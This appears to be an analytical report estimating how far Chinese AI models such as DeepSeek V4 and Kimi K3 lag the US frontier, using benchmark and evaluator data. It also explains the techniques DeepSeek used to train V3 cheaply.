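The overall scores resemble chess Elo ratings. According to CAISI, every additional 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 92% chance, and if V4 has 10%, GPT-5.5 has 57%. On a task that V4 solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can be at most 3 percentage points better. The factor of three is evidently rounded, because CAISI's later assessment of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 equated 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds. On that scale, 460 points make the odds 14 times as high.

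The twelvefold odds correspond to a lag of about eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at almost the same time as V4, and CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI also found that the US frontier generally leads the Chinese one by about that much. If GPT-5 also scored around 800, the frontier had climbed 460 points in that time, or more than 50 points a month. The statistical uncertainty in V4's score, 28 points either way, could therefore change the lag by only about two weeks, far less than the choice of benchmarks could.

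CAISI measured an eight-month lag just after DeepSeek released a new model, when the lag should be shortest. Epoch AI's seven-month average also includes the long waits between Chinese releases. CAISI's result is therefore worse for China than the one-month difference suggests.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The estimate is based on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four and five months old, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both about two months old. Those comparisons alone would support a lag of two to four months, so DeepSeek's estimate was a little conservative.

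DeepSeek was less positive about V4's work as an agent, which involves using software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In its internal tests, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. Those models were seven and five months old, respectively, so the lag on this kind of work was between five and seven months, not far from CAISI's figure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* considered DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek had admitted.

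Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek compared V4 with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on more than 20 benchmarks. V4 had the highest rating on Codeforces programming problems, at 3,206 compared with 3,168 for GPT-5.4, and was within 0.2 percentage points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It did worse on factual knowledge, answering 58% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, compared with 76% for Gemini. CAISI concluded that these results would make V4 about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a more generous reading than DeepSeek's own.

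V4 did worst on three tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test run on V4, therefore counted as much as all the mathematics contests combined. If the weights apply to the nine benchmarks run on V4, those three tests carried half the weight in its score.

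V4 may well be better than GPT-5 on other kinds of test. CAISI had run four of the same benchmarks on GPT-5 in 2025, and V4 scored higher on all four, including SWE-bench Verified (74% against 63%) and OTIS-AIME (97% against 92%). CAISI may have changed its settings in between, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that V4 came out level with GPT-5 overall because of weaker results on the other benchmarks.

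Held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, could show whether a developer has trained its model for particular tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 was five percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench may suggest that DeepSeek trained for the public test, but it does not prove it.

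But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern, scoring one point below V4 on SWE-bench Verified and three points below it on PortBench. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. V4's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond isn't clear evidence of training for public tests either, since CAISI took the benchmark's 285 challenges from an existing cybersecurity training platform. CAISI's results therefore show that V4 is weaker on these tests but don't establish the cause.

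Test conditions also explain some of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek measured 80.6% for V4 and CAISI measured 74%, while their figures for Opus 4.6 were only about two points apart. DeepSeek used its own software and allowed up to 500 steps, whereas CAISI used a standard agent with a fixed token budget, which limits how much text a model may process. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so a basic error in running the model is unlikely.

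CAISI's mix of tests is probably more relevant to forecasting AGI, because the research that *AI 2027* expects AI to automate depends more on programming and long tasks than on contest mathematics. On those abilities, the lag is fairly similar in DeepSeek's internal tests (five to seven months) and CAISI's evaluation (eight months).

### Objections to CAISI's figure

Outsiders can't check a private test, and when CAISI published its results, it had promised but not yet released a detailed description of PortBench. V4's cybersecurity score was also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the rest with the fitted formula. However, secrecy makes a held-out benchmark useful, and Epoch AI's figure of a six to eight month lag for leading Chinese models came mostly from other tests.

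CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model in the comparison because CAISI excluded others that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. It also counted only tasks that both models solved. The comparison gives a reasonable idea of what equal performance costs, but it is little help in judging how V4 compares with frontier models for a customer on a fixed budget. The eight-month figure doesn't account for V4's price either, which matters if Chinese companies mainly want wide adoption.

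CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. When NIST published the evaluation of V3.1, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article contrasted CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the countries widening, with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly constant. The two charts might be compatible, since a constant lag in months becomes a wider gap in points when the frontier speeds up.

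CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and didn't choose tests by their results. That rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well, but the suite could still have favored American strengths from the start, and its emphasis on cybersecurity and software agents does favor them. Still, CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper, even though in September it had reported that a US model could match V3.1 for 35% less. Estimates from Epoch AI, which is outside government, are also only slightly lower than CAISI's.

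### Why percentages do not give months

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". As of March 2026, it put the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The figure is based on their scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

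That percentage has no meaning, because the zero point of an Elo-type scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. The difference in points is meaningful, since a 39-point lead on a standard Elo scale means voters would prefer Opus about 56% of the time.

Even a gap in accuracy doesn't convert directly into time. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on the OTIS-AIME contest and by 34 on PortBench. To get a lag from Arena, one would have to find when an American model first reached 1,464 points.

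A lag measured on Arena would reflect what voters like, which isn't quite the same as capability. People often can't tell which of two good answers to an ordinary question came from the stronger model, so models can be close on Arena and far apart on difficult tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was only five points, or 0.4%, behind OpenAI's o1 on Arena. In September, CAISI tested DeepSeek's best model and found it far behind the American frontier in software and cybersecurity.

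## How Kimi K3 and unreleased US models change the estimate

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, seemed to have caught up with the frontier when it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model yet, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by July 27. K3 beat every American model on the market on one popular test but trailed a seven-month-old model on another, so it is hard to fit into any forecast that gives China a single lag.

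### Why the US lead seemed to be gone

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, which the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 tallied in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Fable 5, and a week after Sol.

Outside testers also rated K3 highly. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index that leans towards economically useful work. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 57, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 (60) and Sol (59) scored higher. K3 also ranked first in Arena's user votes on front-end coding. The Decoder reported a score of 1,679 for K3, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol, and noted that no Chinese model had led that ranking before.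 On a standard Elo scale, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer K3's web pages to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* concluded that a Chinese model had caught up with systems that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago". US officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

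Moonshot itself was more modest, writing that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" and naming Fable 5 and Sol. Jack Clark quoted the passage in his newsletter.

### What the 35 benchmarks left out

Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision and agent tasks, eight tested coding, and three tested knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 pointed out that the list had no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and almost no serious mathematics. The number of wins on this list is therefore weak evidence of overall ability, though it supports the narrower claim that K3 was level with the US frontier in coding.

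K3 did badly in mathematics. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. scaling01 found that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 therefore lagged by at least seven months in difficult mathematics, though it had no lag in web page design.

One explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 for the most closely watched tests. Clark suspected this in *Import AI 465* because he found K3 brittle, but he gave no measurements, and he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. K3's score on AA-Briefcase is also evidence against this explanation. Artificial Analysis built the test from realistic office tasks and thousands of input files and keeps it entirely private, so Moonshot couldn't have trained on its questions. K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable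 5's 1,574 and 727 points above Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. It seems more likely that K3 really was good at coding and office work, and that Moonshot had put less effort into other abilities.

K3's price advantage also depended on the test. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more than Opus 4.8 to run on AA-Briefcase and took nearly an hour per task. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs many more words per task.

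### Seven lags for one model

scaling01 worked out K3's lag on two indexes, both from the release dates of neighboring models and from trend lines. The same analysis then asked how long Chinese labs would take to match the strongest American model of the spring. The results run from about one month to 11.

| What the estimate measures | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| How far back the US frontier was at K3's level, Artificial Analysis index | Neighboring models | 1.2–1.6 |
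| The same | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| How far back the US frontier was at K3's level, Epoch Capabilities Index | Neighboring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| The same | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| Time from Mythos Preview to a Chinese equal | Moonshot's trend | 8.6 (7.1–10.6) |
| The same | Zhipu AI's trend | 8.8 (6.6–12.5) |
| The same | Trend of the best Chinese models | 11.0 (8.7–14.4) |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 1.6 months old, and Fable 5, which was 1.2 months old. Interpolating between them gives a lag of 1.5 months, but this estimate depends heavily on when Anthropic chose to release the two models. Using trend lines instead gives a lag of 2.9 months, about twice as long. The same trend lines project that Chinese models will overtake American ones on this index in late 2027.

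scaling01 doesn't trust this index as a measure of general ability. Agent tasks and short programming problems carry 58% of its weight, the company picks the weights by hand, and a point on an easy test counts for as much as a point on a hard one. The Epoch index avoids these problems, but it did not yet have a score for K3.

To fill the gap, scaling01 first predicted K3's Epoch score from its Artificial Analysis score. The two indexes correlate well, but a straight line fits them poorly because the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100 while Epoch's has no upper limit. scaling01 therefore wrote each Artificial Analysis score as a fraction p and converted it to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near the top and bottom of the scale. This cut the average error by 37% and gave K3 a predicted Epoch score of 158.3.

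A later estimate that combined some real results with Moonshot's own figures gave a lower score, 155.5. The difference of almost three points equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. K3 was apparently better at the work Artificial Analysis emphasizes than at other work, although the two estimates' error ranges overlap.

K3 scored 155.5, just above GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months, and they never cross on this index. These figures are close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, even though K3 had just been released.

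These figures are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The 90% interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equivalent to nearly four months of progress. Part of the data comes from Moonshot, which had an interest in the result. Including scores from a few more mathematics tests would probably have lowered K3's position.

### How long until China matches Mythos Preview

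All four of those lags are backward-looking. They depend on when American companies released a model as good as K3, and they would be the same whether the best American model were slightly or vastly better than K3. A forward-looking lag accounts for the size of the lead, but it has to be forecast.

scaling01 chose Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations on April 7, 2026, and published a score only on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Converting that score to the public scale gave about 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Fable 5, which Anthropic later released to everyone, scored 160, so the conversion looks reasonable.

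If the Chinese trend lines are extended, Moonshot's reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, Zhipu AI's on December 31, and the line through the best Chinese models of any company on March 7, 2027. Counting from April 7 gives the lags of 8.6, 8.8 and 11 months. From mid-July, China would need another five to eight months.

K3 was 5.5 points short of 161, and Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so at that rate it needed nearly five more months. The US frontier had covered about the same distance in two months, between GPT-5.3-Codex in early February and Mythos Preview in early April. The forward-looking lag is so much longer than the backward-looking one because American companies had made an unusually large jump just before K3 came out.

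The intervals in the table are too narrow because they treat Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161. At Moonshot's pace, reaching 166 would take seven months longer than reaching 158. The lines also assume that Chinese labs will keep improving at their past rate, even if their supply of chips or access to American models changes. However, a follower may speed up once it knows what to aim for, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI previewed o1.

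### The lag in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and its figures show the lag shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

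The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model even at release. AISI gives the simulation less weight because it has fewer tests of this type. Still, both models lagged further behind on the long task than on the short ones, and DeepSeek and CAISI also found a longer lag when they tested V4 on agent work.

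AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models a little, since its staff made no special effort to maximize their performance. A bigger problem is that the comparison includes no closed models from after February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

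K3 had not repeated them by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test in the week after K3's release. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5.

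Neither institute converted these scores into a lag in months. If GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on short tasks, and K3 was better than GLM-5.2, then K3 was probably no more than about five months behind on those tasks. A model can be only a few months behind the leader and still score less than half as much, if the leader has just made a large jump. The institutes called their results preliminary, and their overall rating of K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do.

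### Models that American labs kept back

Because *AI 2027* compares the best existing models, its lag also depends on how long each side holds its models back.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case from 2026. Anthropic's staff could use it from February 24, and selected organizations got access on April 7. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training. The public therefore got a model of roughly this strength three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

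This changes the most striking figure in the table, K3's lag of only 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag looked that short because Fable 5 was so recent. If Mythos Preview was at least as good as Fable 5 on those tests, a model stronger than K3 had already existed for 4.7 months when K3 came out. Counting from its limited release in April, the lag would be 3.3 months. In that case, much of the apparent catch-up came from the delay in releasing American models.

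The date of Mythos Preview matters less on the Epoch index, because GPT-5.3-Codex had reached almost exactly K3's level 19 days before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The lag between the released models is 5.3 months. It would be six if OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex three weeks before releasing it and Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready. Three weeks is a short time to test a frontier model, so K3 is consistent with the six-month lag that *AI 2027* assumed for mid-2026, and the actual lag is quite possibly longer.

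The model Anthropic's staff had in February may not have been the version the company later described, as scaling01 acknowledges, and Mythos Preview may have been unusual. scaling01 believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in July because of dangerous capabilities and an uncertain legal position, and that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had presumably finished training. On that view, nobody would have talked about China catching up if those models had been on sale. This was a guess about unreleased models, and it doesn't show how much earlier American labs had reached K3's level.

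Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but there is much less evidence about them. scaling01 thinks American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true gap. If so, Chinese labs hold models back for less time, and subtracting their delay from the gap changes the estimate little. But a Chinese company that stopped publishing its best work would look further behind than it was.

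The best-documented unreleased Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, seems to be unreleased because it is unfinished. Zhipu AI had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that it was behind schedule and might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to people familiar with the matter. The company had still been hoping to finish training by the end of 2026. Zhipu AI's trend line predicted that it would match Mythos Preview by December 31, but the delay makes that less likely.

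### The "6%" and the "3%"

News reports put the US lead at 6% in July 2026 and 3% in October. Both figures come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, and are based on LiveBench, a public ranking of models by their answers to questions and puzzles.

The 6% gap is for June, before K3 was publicly available. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* attributes the narrowing, from 9% in May, to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. Bloomberg Intelligence published the figure a week after K3's release, and its analyst Robert Lea cited K3 as a sign that Zhipu's success was no fluke.

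The 3% figure came after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story, gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best model, one of Anthropic's. The gap is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and Chinese models took three of the top 15 places. Lea warned that such rankings change.

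China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) printed the 3% alongside Stanford's 2.7% from March, but the Stanford figure compares two other models by their Arena votes, so it doesn't confirm the 3%. Neither percentage measures a lag in time, and small differences near the top of a test can represent a fair amount of ability. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's model lost.

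### Estimates from the autumn

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 models and Gemini 4. Few estimates of the lag in months exist for this period, and most come from people in Chinese AI. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, but he did not explain how he reached those figures.

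DeepSeek's researchers were less optimistic. In October they privately put their lag at roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). DeepSeek had given the same range for V4 in April. If both estimates were right, the company's lag behind the American frontier stayed about the same for half a year. The researchers also thought the lag could grow to nine months if they completely lost the ability to distill American models. That estimate is probably the origin of the headline on Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which puts Chinese models up to nine months behind. The researchers' nine-month figure is a worst-case forecast, reported second-hand.

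The newest Chinese models leave the size of the lag uncertain. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that V4.1 Flash narrowly beat both Sol and K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agent and coding work. That is impressive for a model with 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as K3. Artificial Analysis placed Alibaba's Qwen models close to the frontier as well. On November 23, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. K3, which dates from July, is in that size range, so by Zhipu AI's own description GLM-5.4 might be no better than K3.

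GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, the American models ranked on either side of K3 on the Epoch index, were ten and nine months old in early December. If no Chinese model had passed K3 on that index by then, the backward-looking lag was nine to ten months. If V4.1 Flash had beaten K3 by three points, the lag would be two or three months shorter at the frontier's recent pace. It would be shorter still if the frontier's jump in the spring fell within those three points.

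## How DeepSeek made V3 cheap to train, and what it cost

DeepSeek's papers, especially those on V3, explain much of how the company stayed within months of the frontier with barely 1% of the world's AI compute. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and put its training cost at $5.576 million. A month later, analysts estimated that the company's servers had cost $1.6 billion, and some reporters treated that figure as a correction of the first.

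V3 was cheap to train mainly because it does little arithmetic for its size and DeepSeek kept its chips computing while they exchanged data. Other methods made the finished model cheaper to run. Most of these methods improved on existing ideas, and US limits on chips prompted only some of them.

### Storing less of the conversation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, which the model uses to calculate the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. The model keeps these keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and reading it can take longer than doing the arithmetic.

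Ordinary attention needs a large cache because it makes many comparisons in parallel, called heads, each with its own keys and values. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models save memory by having groups of heads share one set of keys and values, which limits how much the heads' comparisons can differ.

DeepSeek introduced another solution, multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model in May 2024. The model multiplies each token's internal representation by a matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and stores only that list. Other matrices rebuild the keys and values for every head from it when needed. Training adjusts these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the short list can keep most of what the heads use.

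*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token for attention, while Llama 3.1-405B stores 516. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama. V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number, so 70 kilobytes is 576 numbers per layer. Ordinary attention with V3's 128 heads would need 32,768, or 57 times as many.

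Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the cache saving from latent attention at about 93.3% compared with standard attention. But that figure comes from DeepSeek's comparison of V2 with its older 67-billion-parameter model. The older model already shared keys and values between heads, and V2 also stored each number in fewer bits, so 93.3% doesn't measure the effect of latent attention alone. DeepSeek ran a cleaner test on two large models that differed mainly in their attention. The one with latent attention needed 4% of the other's cache and scored slightly better.

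Latent attention helps when a model generates text, as V3 did during the reinforcement learning that later produced R1. It did little to make V3's main training run cheap, because in that run the model processed whole texts at once and didn't need the cache. The export rules probably didn't prompt DeepSeek to develop it, since they had not reduced the memory of DeepSeek's chips, and every company that serves long conversations has the same memory problem.

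But it does count against the low opinion of Chinese research expressed in *Situational Awareness*, since V2 came out a month before that forecast. Patel and colleagues reported that many leading US labs had taken notice of latent attention.

### Many small experts

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few experts in each set. The model can then have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. The idea dates from 1991, and by 2021 Google had applied it to large language models, including GShard. Developers often used only a few experts per layer, such as 8 or 16, and sent each token to one or two of them.

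*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this design. With so few experts, each has to cover unrelated subjects, and several end up learning the same common knowledge. DeepSeek's team split each expert into four smaller ones and used four times as many per token, which requires the same amount of arithmetic. Choosing 8 experts out of 64 instead of 2 out of 16 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to more than four billion. The team also added a shared expert that processes every token and can hold the common knowledge. They credited a prototype of the shared expert to an earlier group, which had introduced it for engineering reasons.

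The team tested the design on models with two billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The GShard model reached a loss (prediction error) of 1.867, and the DeepSeek design reached 1.808. To match that, GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large, which raised the model's total arithmetic by about a third. A dense model with as many parameters reached 1.806 but needed nearly six times as much arithmetic as the DeepSeek design. At this small scale, leaving most of the parameters unused for each token therefore barely raised the loss.

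Splitting the experts into smaller ones seems to have mattered more than exactly how shared experts were used. Performance kept improving as the team increased the number of experts from 16 to 32 and then 64, while models with one, two or four shared experts performed almost equally well. Switching off the shared expert in a finished model raised the loss to 2.414, even with an extra ordinary expert in its place. This shows that the model depended on its shared expert, but a model trained without one might have spread the same knowledge among its other experts.

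The savings persisted in larger models. A 16-billion-parameter version roughly matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model while using about 40% of the arithmetic, after both were trained on the same two trillion tokens. It was better at recalling facts but worse on multiple-choice exams, scoring 45.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 48.2% for the dense model.

V3 takes the design much further. Each expert layer has 256 ordinary experts and one shared expert, and each token goes to the shared expert and eight of the others. The model uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token. The table uses figures from Zhao and colleagues, who measured training arithmetic in billions of FLOP (GFLOP) for texts of 4,096 tokens.

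| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training arithmetic per token | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 GFLOP | 70 KB |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 GFLOP | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 GFLOP | 516 KB |

Google had no shortage of chips when it developed mixtures of experts. Every company that pays for compute has a reason to use them, and a chip shortage strengthens that reason.

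### Keeping every expert busy

Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and receives still more tokens, until the model relies on a few experts and the rest learn little. Uneven use also wastes chip time, because the experts are on different chips and the chips with less-used experts have to wait for the busy ones.

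Developers usually prevented this by adding a penalty for uneven use, or "auxiliary loss", to the quantity that training minimizes. A penalty strong enough to balance the load also makes the model worse at predicting text, because training is no longer optimizing for prediction alone. Google had also tried having each expert select the tokens it processes. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert selects a token then depends on later tokens in the text. During training, the model can use this information to work out the next token instead of learning to predict it from earlier ones.

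Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found a way around the penalty. Most of them worked at DeepSeek. Their method gives each expert an adjustable number, its bias:

1. The router scores every expert for the current token.
2. It adds each expert's bias to its score and picks the experts with the highest totals.
3. It combines the chosen experts' outputs using the original scores, without the biases.
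4. After each batch of text, the training program lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of those that received fewer. Each change is small, at 0.001.

The biases change which experts the model uses without changing its training objective. In a three-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary penalty, the busiest expert received 52% more tokens than average. With the biases, it received 4% more. Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, fell from 7.97 to 7.92. A one-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

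The improvement in prediction is less than 1%, so the method's main benefit is better use of the chips. A lab could also test the idea with little compute, since the largest of these models was about 200 times smaller than V3.

### Shorter numbers and an extra prediction

Most developers trained language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which need half as much memory and half as much bandwidth between chips. Nvidia's chips can also multiply them about twice as fast.

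Eight bits can represent only 256 different values. A program can stretch those values over any range by multiplying them by a common scale, but if one number in a large group is unusually big, the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by using small groups, with a separate scale for each run of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and each block of 128 by 128 weights. The chips also lose precision when they add many 8-bit products, so DeepSeek used more precise numbers for the addition.

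Zhao and colleagues tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open-weight model that had used it. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading US labs had been training this way for some time. DeepSeek may therefore have independently worked out and published a method its American competitors already knew.

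V3 also learned to predict two tokens at a time, whereas ordinary training has a model predict only the next one. A small additional module predicts the second token, so the model learns more from the same text. DeepSeek credited the idea to earlier work by researchers at Meta, and Patel and colleagues wrote that nobody had used it on this scale before.

DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter test model with and without the extra module. The module raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5% to 53.7%, but lowered its MMLU score by about one point. Most other scores rose slightly. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the nine-point gain is less certain than it looks.

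This method slightly increases the computation needed for training, but it makes the finished model faster. V3 can predict the second token in advance and then check it. Because 80–90% of these predictions are right, it produces text about 1.8 times as fast.

### Working around slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the export controls of 2022. The H800 does the arithmetic of AI training as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. In October 2023, the US banned sales of the H800 to China as well.

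Slower links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts. Every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. In V3's training, this transfer took about as long as the computing. If the chips had finished each transfer before starting to compute, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, that divides the model's layers among groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line, and sends small batches of text through them. While the chips compute for one batch, they exchange data for another. Pipelines of this kind were already common, but DualPipe overlapped almost all of the communication with computation. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent only about two seconds waiting for work from other groups.

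The company also changed the model to suit the hardware. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the connections between servers are slower still, at about a quarter of the speed of the links inside them. V3 therefore limits each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending chip transmits the token once to each server, and the faster internal links pass it on. In the worst case, this at least halves the traffic between servers.

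The export rules don't fully explain that restriction. With unrestricted H100s, the internal links would have been about nine times as fast as the connections between servers, so DeepSeek would have had even more reason to keep traffic inside each server. The H800's slower links more clearly affected how DeepSeek divided the work. Tensor parallelism, a common method, splits each multiplication among several chips and needs very fast links between them. Zhao and colleagues avoided it in training because it was inefficient on the H800.

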